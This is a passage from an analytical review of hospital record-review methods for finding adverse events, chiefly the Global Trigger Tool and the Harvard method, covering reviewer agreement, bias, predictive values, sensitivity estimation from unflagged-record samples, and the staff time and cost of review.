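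Sharek, Parry and colleagues (2011) ran a larger test of the GTT in North Carolina, reported in *Performance Characteristics of a Methodology to Quantify Adverse Events over Time*. They sampled ten records per quarter from each of ten hospitals over six years, 2,400 in all. A team from each hospital and an external team from a contract research organisation reviewed the same records. A tenth of the records were reviewed a second time to measure agreement between reviewers. Griffin and Resar were among the researchers, so the test of their tool was not wholly independent.

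*Measurement of patient safety* (Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of 24 studies of either method. Most recently, Tvete, Deilkås and Neef reported in January 2026 on five trained and experienced Norwegian GTT teams that all reviewed the same 200 records.

A much smaller study, *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, covers only injuries from drugs, but the same pair of experts reviewed 25 of its patients again a year later. The table gives the kappa values from all five.

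| Study | Presence of an adverse event | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent adverse events |
| Sharek and colleagues | 0.40 to 0.60 | Same range, which also covers number and severity |
| Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues | 0.65 for the GTT, 0.55 for the Harvard method | |
| Tvete and colleagues | 0.48 | |
| *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* | 0.24 between reviewers, 0.74 for the same pair a year later | 0.67 to 0.93 for causation, severity and preventability, same pair |

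The Norwegian result deserves the most weight for comparing hospitals because it comes from five experienced teams. In 115 of the 200 records (57.5 percent), all five agreed on whether an adverse event had occurred, though unanimity among five teams is a demanding standard. Tvete and colleagues also report a value of 0.65 for Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Together, kappa and AC1 imply that two teams agreed on about 79 percent of records on average, and that a typical team found an event in about 28 percent. Some of the disagreement was systematic, since two of the teams found events in significantly more records than the others.

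An earlier Swedish study had a similar design but a worse result. In *Assessment of adverse events in medical care*, Schildmeijer, Nilsson and Årestedt (2012) had five experienced teams review the same 50 admissions, and together the teams identified 42 different adverse events. Eggenschwiler and colleagues list the study's rate as 30 events per 100 admissions, which would be 15 events in 50 records. If a typical team found that many, it must have missed most of the 42.

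Reviewers seem to agree no better on an event's severity than on whether it happened. Schildmeijer and colleagues found poor agreement on both. The high agreement on severity in the drug study doesn't contradict this, because it comes from the same two experts and covers only events that the pair had identified both times. The calculation therefore excludes the hardest cases, in which reviewers disagree about whether an event happened.

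Reviewers agree least about negligence, with a kappa about half that for the presence of an adverse event in the table. This is some reason to distrust preventability ratings too, since both require judging what the staff should have done. A hospital can therefore trust its count of injuries more than any estimate of how many it could have avoided.

### Hindsight, anchoring and consensus

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In their comparison of adverse events in Dutch patients who died in hospital and patients who went home, Baines and colleagues (2015) list it among the standard limitations of record review. For example, a reviewer who knows that the man with rectal bleeding in the Harvard study had colon cancer will find the physician's limited examination plainly inadequate, but the physician saw a patient with a common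 complaint that usually has a harmless cause.

The bias should affect judgments of preventability most, judgments of causation less, and judgments of whether an injury occurred hardly at all. The GTT's reviewers avoid much of it by not rating preventability. Researchers who need that rating can partly reduce the bias by having reviewers read the notes only up to the critical decision and write down what they would have done, before they learn what happened next.

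Anchoring is the tendency of a first answer to influence later ones. The GTT makes anchoring more likely because the physician starts from the primary reviewers' summary sheet and is unlikely to notice an event that they left out. The physician's agreement with them is therefore weak evidence that they were right. A hospital could instead ask the physician to score a few records before seeing the primary reviewers' findings, which would take more of the physician's time only for those records.

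Discussion between reviewers helps when one of them has overlooked a fact, such as a blood test taken before the patient received morphine, but it is counterproductive when the junior reviewer simply gives way. The final sheet shows agreement in both cases, so hospitals that want to tell them apart need to keep the scores each reviewer gave before the discussion.

Global Trigger Tool teams always settle their differences internally, but this doesn't make separate teams agree with each other. The five Norwegian teams still differed from one another, as did the five Swedish ones.

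### Can an unreliable judgement be the reference standard?

Researchers who measure a screen's PPV or sensitivity treat the physicians' decision as the truth. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues say record review is widely accepted as the "gold standard" for finding adverse events, but Griffin and Resar, whose own tool depends on it, write that no gold standard exists. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found no study that had tested the validity of either record review method, meaning whether the events that reviewers record are the ones that really happened. They suggest checking the results against autopsies, clinical registries and direct observation of care.

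The objection is serious, as the two reviewers with a kappa of 0.5 show. If we treat the second reviewer's 20 events as the truth, the first reviewer found only 12 of them, a sensitivity of 60 percent. If we treat the first reviewer's events as the truth instead, the second reviewer's sensitivity is also 60 percent. Each appears to miss two-fifths of all harm, even though neither is worse than the other. A computerized screen that did as well as a good nurse would have the same low measured sensitivity.

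In the North Carolina study, Sharek and colleagues compared both teams with a group of experienced GTT users. The hospital teams had a sensitivity of 49 percent and a specificity of 94 percent, and the external teams 34 and 93 percent. Some of the events that only the experienced users recorded were probably real ones that the teams overlooked, but others may have been close calls on which a second group of experts would have agreed with the teams.

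Defenders of record review reply, first, that training improves agreement. Griffin and Resar have new reviewers work through five sample records and then a practice set from their own hospital, without a time limit, and compare their answers. In *Automated Fall Detection Algorithm With Global Trigger Tool, Incident Reports*, two nurses practised on 15 charts, discussed five of them with a physician, and reached a kappa of 0.96 on the number of adverse events. But the Norwegian teams had training too. Training in separate hospitals can even reduce agreement between teams if each sets its own rule about vomiting.

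There is better support for keeping the team small and stable. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found significantly higher agreement in studies with five or fewer reviewers. The pair of experts in the drug study agreed far better with their own earlier decisions than with other reviewers. They again found all ten events linked to triggers and 22 of the 24 they had first found by reading the chart, and they added two new ones. However, the sample was small, and *An evaluation of the Global trigger Tool method* (2025), a conference abstract about eight GTT teams, notes that there is no consensus in the literature on whether teams can reproduce their own findings.

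Hospitals can also combine several reviewers' ratings, as *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty* (Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania, 2007) recommends. A standard formula predicts that if one reviewer's reliability is r, the average of k independent reviewers' ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Starting from 0.40, roughly the kappa in Thomas and colleagues' study, two reviewers reach 0.57, three reach 0.67 and six reach 0.80. These figures treat kappa as a measure of reliability, which is only approximately right for yes-or-no judgements. Each extra physician costs as much as the one before but improves reliability less. Averaging doesn't correct a bias that all the reviewers share, such as hindsight bias, and the formula doesn't hold if they have seen one another's scores.

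The last reply is the argument Griffin and Resar make about missed events, that a hospital can still follow its own trend if its errors stay constant. Random mistakes in both directions also partly cancel over hundreds of records. Sharek and colleagues conclude that the GTT is suitable for tracking local and national rates, but Tvete and colleagues want better agreement between teams before Norway uses GTT data in a national indicator of hospital harm. Tvete and colleagues have the stronger case on national figures, because a change of reviewers could look like a change in safety. The defence is reasonable for a single hospital with a stable team.

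With little extra work, a hospital can check whether its review team's standards have shifted. It can mix a few records from two years ago into the current batch, hide the dates, and compare the new decisions with the old ones.

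## How often flags are wrong, and what the second stage costs

Researchers judge a screen against the physicians' decisions, though those are imperfect. By that standard, about 45 percent of GTT flags are false alarms, according to the latest review, by Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues. An earlier review found about 70 percent (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2021), *A Systematic Review of Methods for Medical Record Analysis*).

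| Review | Studies published | Mean PPV, GTT | Mean PPV, Harvard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 2000 to 2017 | 30.4% | 33.4% |
| Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues | 2000 to October 2024 | 54.5% | 43.9% |

The reviews disagree even about which method produces fewer false alarms. Klein and colleagues' figures for the two methods differ by only three percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the Harvard method (21.1 to 45.8 percent) lies inside the one for the GTT (13.3 to 47.6 percent). Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues give no intervals, and they found a predictive value of any kind in only 34 of their 100 studies. Ten of the 75 GTT studies and five of the 15 Harvard studies reported one for the tool as a whole, and teams that calculate a PPV may not be typical.

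### Three PPVs from the same records

Studies disagree partly because, as in the paediatric tests, they use different denominators. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Two Swedish teams reviewed the same 350 orthopaedic admissions, one team with each method, using the same broad definition of an adverse event. The last three rows of the table give three different PPVs, calculated from the counts above them.

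| | Harvard method | GTT |
|---|---|---|
| Flags (criteria or triggers found) | 466 | 737 |
| Flags linked to an adverse event | 188 | 224 |
| Records with at least one flag | 195 | 233 |
| Records the nurse forwarded | 111 | 132 |
| Records in which physicians confirmed harm | 100 | 85 |
| PPV per flag | 40% | 30% |
| PPV per flagged record | 51% | 36% |
| PPV per forwarded record | 90% | 64% |

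With the Harvard method, 60 percent of flags were wrong if all flagged records are counted, but only 10 percent were wrong among the records nurses forwarded to physicians. A hospital planning its physicians' time needs the PPV per forwarded record. To compare two screens, it needs the PPV per flagged record, which doesn't depend on how strictly the nurses sorted the flags. The GTT's 64 percent may be slightly too high, because its physicians also checked a tenth of the records the nurse held back, and some of the harm they confirmed may have come from those.

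The PPV per flag depends heavily on a few common triggers. The GTT nurse recorded anti-nausea drugs 74 times and a sharp fall in haemoglobin 66 times, but together these led to the detection of only three adverse events. Without these two triggers, the PPV per flag would rise from 30 to 37 percent. The physicians' workload might hardly change, since the nurse could already hold such records back.

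The PPV of single triggers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in the studies that Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues collected, but rare triggers can easily produce such extremes. In the Swedish comparison, the three GTT triggers with a PPV of 100 percent each occurred only once or twice. Most of the triggers with a PPV of 0 were just as rare, including an INR above 6, which occurred once.

A flag can be informative even when the patient was not injured. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work*, apparently based on the same admissions, also counts no-harm incidents, in which something went wrong without injuring the patient. It links 28 percent of the Harvard criteria found in the records to such incidents. Only eight of the 87 flags for the catch-all criterion "any other undesirable outcome" marked adverse events, but 72 marked no-harm incidents, so a hospital that also wants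 to learn from errors would keep this criterion.

The physicians' threshold also affects the PPV. Of the eight studies in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, four required a causation score of at least 4 out of 6 to count an adverse event, while two accepted a score of 2. Physicians confirm more flags at the lower threshold, so the PPV rises even though the screen is no better.

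### Averages that do not fit together

Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence together determine both predictive values, so if all the figures come from the same records, we can work out the prevalence from some of them and use it to check the rest. *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland* compared hospital coding data with chart review, and its figures are consistent. The sensitivity of 38.1 percent, specificity of 97.9 percent and positive predictive value of 84.6 percent imply a prevalence of about 23 percent. With that prevalence, the negative predictive value should be 84 percent, which matches the reported figure.

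The four GTT averages could not all have come from a single set of records. A sensitivity of 86.6 percent, a specificity of 68.2 percent and a PPV of 54.5 percent imply a prevalence of about 31 percent and a negative predictive value of about 92 percent. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 80.9 percent, which would require a prevalence of about 55 percent at the same sensitivity and specificity.

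The likely reason is that each figure is an unweighted average over the studies that reported it. In the table for the Harvard method, the mean PPV comes from three studies, and the specificity and negative predictive value come from one. The mean sensitivity averages four values from three studies. A Japanese study of 200 records counts twice, once for each of its two reviewers, while the Harvard study of 30,000 records counts once.

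The mean PPV for the Harvard method also mixes denominators. One of its three values, the 40.3 percent from *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, is per flag, while another, 37.9 percent, appears to be per patient. Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues decided against a formal meta-analysis because the studies' methods differed too much, and the same objection applies to their simple averages. Those averages are not enough to support their conclusion that the GTT has "relatively strong predictive values".

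### The specificity of 11.5 percent

The Harvard method's reported specificity of 11.5 percent would mean that the screen flags almost nine in ten patients who were not harmed. That figure comes from *Prevalence, characteristics, and impact of adverse events in 34 Madrid hospitals* (Valencia Martín, Vicente-Guijarro and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 9,975 inpatients in May 2019 and estimated that 11.9 percent had an adverse event.

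The other figures that Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues take from this study are a sensitivity of 73.9 percent, a PPV of 37.9 percent and a negative predictive value of 37.8 percent. The four figures are consistent with one another only if about 42 percent of the patients had an adverse event. At the reported adverse event rate of 11.9 percent, the PPV would be about 10 percent. By these figures, the screen is also worse than chance, because it flags a larger share of unharmed patients than of harmed ones.

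These figures can't describe the whole survey. *Surgery Is in Itself a Risk Factor for the Patient* (Aranaz-Ostáriz, Gea-Velázquez De Castro and colleagues, 2022), which analysed the survey's surgical patients, explains that staff screened every inpatient but reassessed only those with a positive item. Calculating specificity also requires deciding whether unflagged patients were harmed. The 11.5 percent therefore probably comes from a smaller, selected group in which harm was much more common, and it shouldn't be used as the specificity of the Harvard method.

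Other evidence suggests a far higher specificity. *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, which checked unflagged records, estimates a specificity of 58 percent and a sensitivity of 92 percent. The Harvard Medical Practice Study itself implies an even higher specificity.

### Following the records through the Harvard study

Brennan and colleagues' screen flagged 7,817 of the 30,195 records, or 26 percent. They estimated that 3.7 percent of hospitalisations involved an adverse event, which corresponds to roughly 1,100 records. This count is approximate because the 3.7 percent is an estimate for the whole state. About 14 percent of the flagged records therefore contained an adverse event, and about 6,700 did not.

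Those 6,700 false alarms came from about 29,000 records without an adverse event, so the false-positive rate was about 23 percent and the specificity about 77 percent. The number of events the screen missed hardly affects these rates, because it would be small compared with 29,000.

The Harvard screen was arguably better than the GTT, even though its PPV was only 14 percent and the GTT's averages 54.5 percent. An adverse event was almost four times as likely in a record the Harvard screen flagged as in one picked at random (14 percent against 3.7). With the GTT averages, a flag raises the probability from about 31 to 54.5 percent, which is less than double. The Harvard study's PPV was low mainly because its narrow definition made adverse events rare.

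Bates and colleagues (2023) reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 American hospitals with an adapted GTT and found at least one adverse event in about 660 of them (23.6 percent). That is more than six times the Harvard rate, although the broader definition accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

### How PPV depends on prevalence

A hospital can predict its PPV if it knows the screen's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) and the prevalence of adverse events (P). The flagged records consist of true alarms, Se × P, and false alarms, (1 − Sp) × (1 − P). Added together, they give the forwarding rate, assuming that every flagged record goes on to a physician:

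Forwarding rate = Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P)

The PPV is the true alarms' share of that total:

PPV = Se × P / [Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P)]

If 100 of 1,000 records contain an adverse event, a screen with the GTT's average sensitivity and specificity flags 87 of those 100 records and 286 of the other 900. The physicians receive 373 records, 23 percent of which contain an adverse event. The next table repeats the calculation for other prevalences.

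| Prevalence | Records forwarded per 1,000 | PPV | Records forwarded for each one with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 482 | 54% | 1.9 |
| 23.6% | 447 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 373 | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 323 | 2.7% | 37 |

When the prevalence of harm falls from 30 to 1 percent, the physicians' workload falls by only a third. The screen has a false-positive rate of 31.8 percent, so it would forward 318 of every 1,000 records even if no patient had been harmed.

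Prevalence differs enough within a single hospital to change a screen's PPV substantially. In the Madrid survey, Aranaz-Ostáriz and colleagues found adverse events in 15.8 percent of surgical-department patients who had an operation and 8.7 percent of those who did not. The screen in the table would have a PPV of 34 percent in the first group and 21 percent in the second.

The variation between hospitals is much larger. Eggenschwiler and colleagues report a pooled rate of 30 adverse events per 100 admissions, but estimate that a new study could find between 5.4 and 164.7. At the lower end, at most 5.4 percent of admissions could involve harm, and the PPV would be at most 13 percent. These extremes come from studies with different patients and definitions.

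A high PPV is therefore weak evidence of an efficient screen. The New Zealand Health Quality & Safety Commission's *The global trigger tool* (2016) describes the tool as apparently efficient because some studies recorded high PPVs, but those studies may have reviewed patients who were often harmed. A screen can also reach a high PPV while missing most of the harm. In the Irish coding data, 85 percent of flags were right, but 62 percent of the admissions with harm were not flagged.

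The negative predictive value can make a screen look better than it is. Klein and colleagues found only one study that reported it for the GTT, at 99 percent. If 1 percent of records contain an adverse event, a screen that never flags anything also has a negative predictive value of 99 percent.

At a prevalence of 10 percent, better specificity raises the PPV much more than better sensitivity does, because records without harm outnumber records with it nine to one. If the screen's sensitivity rose from 86.6 to 95 percent, its PPV would rise only from 23 to 25 percent. If its specificity rose from 68.2 to 90 percent instead, the PPV would reach 49 percent, and the physicians would receive 177 of every 1,000 screened records instead of 373. But raising specificity usually requires stricter triggers, which may miss more harm.

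### What the second stage can correct

Physicians make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 90 percent of the adverse events they receive and reject 95 percent of the false alarms. We can use these invented rates to follow the same 1,000 records to the end of the review.

| | Records with an adverse event | Records without one | PPV | Sensitivity so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 100 | 900 | | |
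| Flagged by the screen | 87 | 286 | 23% | 87% |
| Confirmed by physicians | 78 | 14 | 84% | 78% |

The second stage raises precision because the physicians remove 19 of every 20 false alarms but only one of every ten real events. Multiplying the false-positive rates of the two stages, 31.8 percent and 5 percent, gives an overall false-positive rate of about 1.6 percent.

Sensitivities multiply in the same way, so the two stages together find about 78 percent of the records with harm (86.6 percent × 90 percent). Even if the physicians recognized harm in every record that had it, the combined sensitivity couldn't exceed the screen's, because 13 of the 100 records with harm never reach them. The hospital in this example reports 92 records with harm, close to the true 100 only because 14 wrongly confirmed records offset some of the 22 it missed.

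In the Swedish comparison, the GTT team confirmed 99 adverse events after the normal two stages. The researchers then asked the team's physicians about 43 events that the team had not identified, and the physicians accepted 38 of them, including cases of urinary retention, pressure ulcers and wound infections. The physicians could add these events only because another team had searched the same records. The study attributes some of the misses to unfamiliarity with orthopaedics or the record system, so not all of them were failures of the trigger list.

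A physician who reads a forwarded record in full may find a second injury that the nurse overlooked. This raises the event count, but it doesn't reveal harm in records the nurse didn't forward.

### When the rates can be multiplied

The multiplication is exact if the physicians' sensitivity and specificity were measured on flagged records. Hospitals may instead have figures from a random sample of all records, and multiplying by those is correct only if the two stages are conditionally independent. This means that when a record contains harm, physicians are as likely to recognise it whether or not the record was flagged, and when a record contains no harm, they are as likely to reject it whether or not it was flagged.

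Neither condition is likely to hold. A patient who died of heart failure after an operation is easier to mistake for a victim of poor care than one who went home well, and the screen is also more likely to flag the record of the patient who died. The harmless records that physicians receive are therefore harder to judge than harmless records in general. If physicians correctly reject 85 percent of them rather than 95 percent, they wrongly confirm 43 records in the example instead of 14, and the final PPV drops from 84 to 64 percent.

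Among records with harm, the dependence usually has the opposite effect. A large haemorrhage with a return to surgery is obvious to both the nurse and the physician, while both may overlook a subtle drug reaction. The flagged injuries are therefore the easier ones, and the physicians will recognise more than 90 percent of them. Multiplying the two stages' sensitivities then underestimates the overall sensitivity, though it still can't be higher than the screen's.

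Physicians who anchor on the nurses' summary may also repeat the nurses' mistakes, which makes the two stages' errors less independent. To avoid these problems, a hospital can have a second panel judge a sample of flagged records without seeing the physicians' decisions, and use the results to measure the physicians' accuracy.

### Where the hours go

Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues cite one GTT study with a 20-minute limit for the first stage and a further six minutes for the second. At these times, the first stage would take 333 hours for the 1,000 records above, with a prevalence of 10 percent, and the physicians would need 37 hours for the 373 records they receive. If they decide every case correctly, they confirm harm in 87 records. That is about 4.3 hours of review per confirmed record, including 26 minutes of physician time.

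The first stage therefore takes 90 percent of the time. Screening saves almost 300 hours of physician time but increases the total hours. A physician who searched all 1,000 records alone, at 20 minutes each, would need 333 hours, compared with 370 for the two stages together.

Whether that saves money depends on what the first reviewers cost. If a nurse's hour costs half as much as a physician's, a review by one nurse and a physician costs 39 percent less than a review by a physician alone. If two nurses read every record, as Griffin and Resar recommend, the first stage takes 667 hours and the whole review costs 11 percent more than a review by a physician alone, though it should also find more harm.

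The Harvard method can take much more of physicians' time. In a Canadian study that used it, the first stage took 30 minutes per record and the second took 32. At that pace, with the same 373 forwarded records, the first stage would take 500 hours and the physicians' review 199, or 8.1 hours for each record in which they confirm harm. If two physicians review each record independently, as in the original Harvard study, their time doubles to almost 400 hours. GTT physicians need less time because they mainly check a summary.

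But the Harvard method can be faster. In the Swedish comparison, the nurse using it took a median of three minutes per record, and the nurse using the GTT took eight. Median physician times were similar, at six minutes for each Harvard physician and four and eight minutes for the two GTT physicians. If we treat these medians as averages, the Harvard team spent about 17 minutes on review for every record in which it confirmed harm, and the GTT team spent about 42. The true figures are probably higher, because a few long records raise an average more than a median.

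These times are far below the 4.3 hours in the example, partly because 30 percent of the Swedish patients had been harmed. The stays were also short, with a median of four days, and the reviewers were experienced. The Harvard nurse, unlike the GTT nurse, knew the orthopaedic department and its record system, so the difference between three and eight minutes may reflect the nurses more than the methods. Both nurses became faster as they worked through the sample.

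A hospital can estimate its own cost with one more formula. If the first stage takes t₁ minutes per record and the second t₂, then:

Minutes per record with harm found = (t₁ + forwarding rate × t₂) / (Se × P)

With the GTT times, this gives 1.8 hours at a prevalence of 23.6 percent, 4.3 hours at 10 percent and 42 hours at 1 percent. Nearly all of the increase comes from first-stage reviewers reading records that contain no adverse event.

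By the same formula, raising the screen's specificity to 90 percent would save the physicians about 20 of their 37 hours but cut total hours by only 5 percent. Shortening the first review from 20 to 12 minutes would save 133 hours. With the Canadian timings, the same increase in specificity would save about 105 physician hours, or 15 percent of the total.

### What it costs in money

Klein and colleagues searched for studies of what it costs to detect an adverse event and found none that met their criteria. From their own unpublished data, they put the cost of review with the Harvard method at €150,000 a year, or about €1,800 for each potentially preventable adverse event. That works out to about 83 such events a year.

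They also cite a 1995 study, outside their search period, with much lower costs of €103 per adverse event, €241 per preventable one and €11.10 per admission. They converted these amounts at the 2018 exchange rate without adjusting for inflation, but inflation alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference in the cost of finding a preventable event. The 1995 figures imply one adverse event for every nine admissions, so the reviewers had to search few records to find one.

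An adverse event itself costs far more than €241. Klein and colleagues give an average of €4,296, with a range of €2,600 to €6,436 across studies. At €1,800 for each preventable event found, a hospital would recover the cost of review if it prevented about two future events for every five it found. This calculation leaves out patients' suffering and the cost of the safety measures.

There is little evidence on whether hospitals achieve this. Some of the studies Klein and colleagues examined reported small declines in adverse events over several years of review, while others found no improvement. None followed the whole process from the first trigger to safer care at an acceptable cost.

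## Finding out what the screen misses

A hospital can calculate its PPV and its cost per confirmed injury from the flagged records alone. Sensitivity also depends on how many unflagged records contain harm, but physicians don't read those records in ordinary two-stage review. Statisticians call this partial verification because only some records, selected by the screen, get the review that establishes whether they contain harm.

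The Health Quality & Safety Commission notes that in many trigger tool studies, researchers assume they identified every adverse event. Under that assumption, a screen's calculated sensitivity is 100 percent, however many events it misses. To estimate the missed events, reviewers can examine a sample of the unflagged records, called a screen-negative sample, and scale up the results to all unflagged records.

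### A worked example

Suppose a group of hospitals screens 10,000 records and flags 3,000, and physicians confirm harm in 600 of those. Physicians then review in full a random sample of 350 of the 7,000 unflagged records and find harm in seven. Because the sample includes one in 20 unflagged records, each of the seven represents 20 records, so the screen missed harm in about 140.

| | Flagged | Unflagged, in the sample | Unflagged, estimate for all |
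|---|---|---|---|
| With harm | 600 | 7 | 140 |
| Without harm | 2,400 | 343 | 6,860 |
| Total | 3,000 | 350 | 7,000 |

Sensitivity = 600 / (600 + 140) = 81 percent

The estimated prevalence also rises, from 6 percent to 7.4 percent.

An analyst who pooled the 3,350 reviewed records without weighting them would count seven misses instead of 140 and report a sensitivity of 99 percent. The calculated specificity would also fall from 74 to 13 percent, because most of the records without harm are among the 6,650 that nobody reviewed. A similar error may have contributed to the implausible specificity of 11.5 percent from the Madrid survey.

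The estimate is rough because it is based on only seven cases. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for seven in 350 is 0.8 to 4.1 percent. Among 7,000 records, that means between 57 and 286 misses, and a sensitivity between 68 and 91 percent. A sample four times as large, with the same share of harm, would narrow the sensitivity range to about 75 to 87 percent.

Even if the physicians had found no harm in the 350 records, the group couldn't claim that the screen misses nothing. If a share p of the unflagged records contains harm, the chance of drawing 350 without any is (1 − p)³⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.86 percent, or 60 of the 7,000 unflagged records. The group could therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the screen missed no more than about 60 records with harm and that its sensitivity was at least 91 percent. When a sample contains no harm, the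 upper limit on p is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. To claim a sensitivity of at least 95 percent, the group would need a sample of about 665 records with no harm in any of them.

A single hospital will struggle to reach such numbers. If it screens 240 records a year, flags half of them and reviews one in ten of the rest, it has a sample of 12. Finding no harm in those 12 records is compatible with harm in up to 22 percent of all unflagged records. The hospital would need to pool its samples over several years or with other hospitals.

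### Drawing and reviewing the sample

Almost none of the sampled records contain harm, so even a few false positives by the physicians can greatly inflate the estimate. If they wrongly find harm in 2 percent of 350 harm-free records, they will report seven injuries that did not occur. A second physician should therefore check each reported injury independently before anyone multiplies the count by 20.

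Physicians who know that a record is unflagged may also read it less carefully. A hospital can prevent this by mixing the sample with flagged records and removing the nurses' worksheets. The physicians have to read the whole record, because if they use the nurses' triggers and time limit, they will tend to miss the same injuries.

The hospitals can get more information from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where they expect misses, for example among long stays. Each group then needs its own weight. Suppose 1,000 of the 7,000 unflagged records are long stays, and the physicians review 175 of these and 175 of the rest. They find harm in six of the long stays and one of the others. The estimate is 6 × (1,000/175) + 1 × (6,000/175), or about 69 missed records. Using a single weight of 20 (7,000/350) for all seven would give 140, about twice as many.

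### Published sensitivities and their reference standards

Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues list sensitivities of 89.0, 89.3 and 85.7 percent for the Harvard method in a single column. The figures have different reference standards, so they are not repeated measurements of the same quantity.

The 89.0 percent comes from the Harvard study itself. Supervisors screened about 1 percent of the records again on a blank form, and Brennan and colleagues treated the supervisors' results as correct. The figure in their 1989 pilot study was 85 percent. Analysts and supervisors looked for the same 18 criteria, so this test measures how reliably analysts notice them. It provides no information about injuries that meet none of the criteria.

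The other two figures come from a Japanese hospital and use accident reports as the standard. *Validity of retrospective review of medical records* (2008) covered 200 records, half of them from patients with an accident report. Of the reported accidents that met at least one of the 18 criteria, doctors judged 28 to be adverse events. A review that began with a lead nurse's screen identified 25 of the 28, and one that began with a screen by a group of nurses she had trained identified 24. Both reviews missed the same two events because the records described them inadequately. The first review missed one other event, and the second missed two others.

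This test has a gap similar to the Harvard one's, because it left out accidents that met none of the criteria. It also covers only injuries that staff had noticed and reported, which the notes may describe better than other injuries. With 28 events, the 95 percent confidence interval around 89.3 percent is about 72 to 98 percent.

An earlier Japanese study avoided partial verification by having physicians review all 200 records from two private hospitals, whatever the nurses had found (Kobayashi, Ikeda and Sakai, 2005, *The Validation of Conducting Retrospective Chart Reviews by Nurses*). The nurses' screen had a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 60 percent. A nurse supervisor rechecked the records that the first nurses had not flagged, which may explain part of this result. The sensitivity estimate is also imprecise because the study was small. If 20 of the 200 records contained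 harm, a screen with a true sensitivity of 86 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all 20.

The 92 percent sensitivity for deceased patients also comes from a small sample. *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* covered 100 of 2,182 deaths, and only the records with an adverse event count toward the sensitivity.

Published sensitivities for the GTT and related tools vary much more. The Health Quality & Safety Commission cites 95 percent for adult inpatients in one American study but 17 percent for children admitted for ear, nose and throat surgery in another. In a London study, a GTT-derived tool had a sensitivity of 40 percent for preventable drug injuries. These studies cover different patients and injuries, so a hospital can't assume that a sensitivity measured elsewhere applies to its own records.

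Sometimes this kind of check leads researchers to abandon the screen. In the pilot for a Dutch study of general practice, *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, a trigger list missed too many of the incidents that clinicians recognised in the same records. The researchers dropped the list and had two physicians screen the full records of all 1,000 patients.

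### Two methods on the same records

Researchers can have a second team search every record by another method instead of sampling unflagged records. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, a Swedish comparison of the Harvard method and the GTT, did this with 350 orthopaedic admissions. Together, the two teams identified 160 adverse events in 105 records.

| | Harvard method | GTT |
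|---|---|---|
| Events found in the normal two stages | 151 (94%) | 99 (62%) |
| Records in which the team found harm | 100 (95%) | 85 (81%) |
| Events found by this team only | 61 | 9 |
| Events accepted after the cross-check | 155 (97%) | 137 (86%) |

The GTT team detected a much larger share of the records with adverse events than of the events themselves, because it often found one of a patient's injuries and missed another. A hospital using this team would therefore underestimate the percentage of patients with harm less than it would underestimate events per 100 admissions.

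The cross-check separates failures to find an injury from disagreements about whether it counts. The Harvard team had found 38 events that the GTT physicians accepted late and 23 that the GTT physicians did not accept. Of the nine events that only the GTT team had found, the Harvard physicians accepted four: two pressure ulcers, an episode of pain and an infusion that had leaked into the surrounding tissue.

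The GTT team missed mostly minor events, but it also missed a pulmonary embolism, an initial operation of the wrong kind and two permanent injuries. The 20-minute limit can explain at most five of the misses. Many of the others belonged under the catch-all triggers for procedures and general care, so a longer list of triggers would not necessarily have helped.

These percentages overstate sensitivity, because the 160 events include only those that at least one team found. The overlap between the teams gives a rough estimate of how many events both missed. The Harvard team found 90 of the GTT team's 99 events, or 91 percent. If it found the same share of all events, its 151 imply a total of about 166, six more than the teams found together. This calculation, called capture-recapture, assumes that each team's misses are independent of the other's. In practice, an injury that the notes barely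 mention is hard for both teams to find, so the true total is probably higher.

The study also had a physician read every tenth record that the nurse had screened out under each method. For the Harvard team, this was about 24 of 239 records, and the physician found no further events. That result alone would be compatible with harm in more than 25 of the 239. The second team's search was far more informative, since it added only five records with harm to the Harvard team's 100.

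The comparison can't show that the Harvard method is more sensitive than the GTT, because only one team used each method. The Harvard nurse was familiar with the department, and the teams also judged minor injuries differently. The GTT reviewers had not counted leaking infusions as adverse events, because these often needed no treatment. A crossover design, in which each team used both methods on different records, would have separated the effect of the method from that of the team.

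### Voluntary reports and billing codes

Classen and colleagues compared the GTT with cheaper methods in 2011, using 795 records from three large academic medical centres. One alternative was voluntary incident reporting. The other was a set of Patient Safety Indicators, which a computer calculates from the diagnosis and procedure codes that hospitals record for billing. Sharek gives the results:

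| Method | Adverse events found | Share of 393 |
|---|---|---|
| GTT | 354 | 90% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

The three counts add up to exactly 393, so the total appears to be the sum of what the three methods found, although Sharek describes it as the events that expert chart review detected. If it is the sum, nine-tenths of the reference standard for the GTT came from the GTT itself, and the standard omits any injury that all three methods missed. A simple sum also implies no overlap between the methods' counts, so either the researchers credited each event to a single method, or the GTT missed all 39 events that the other two methods identified.

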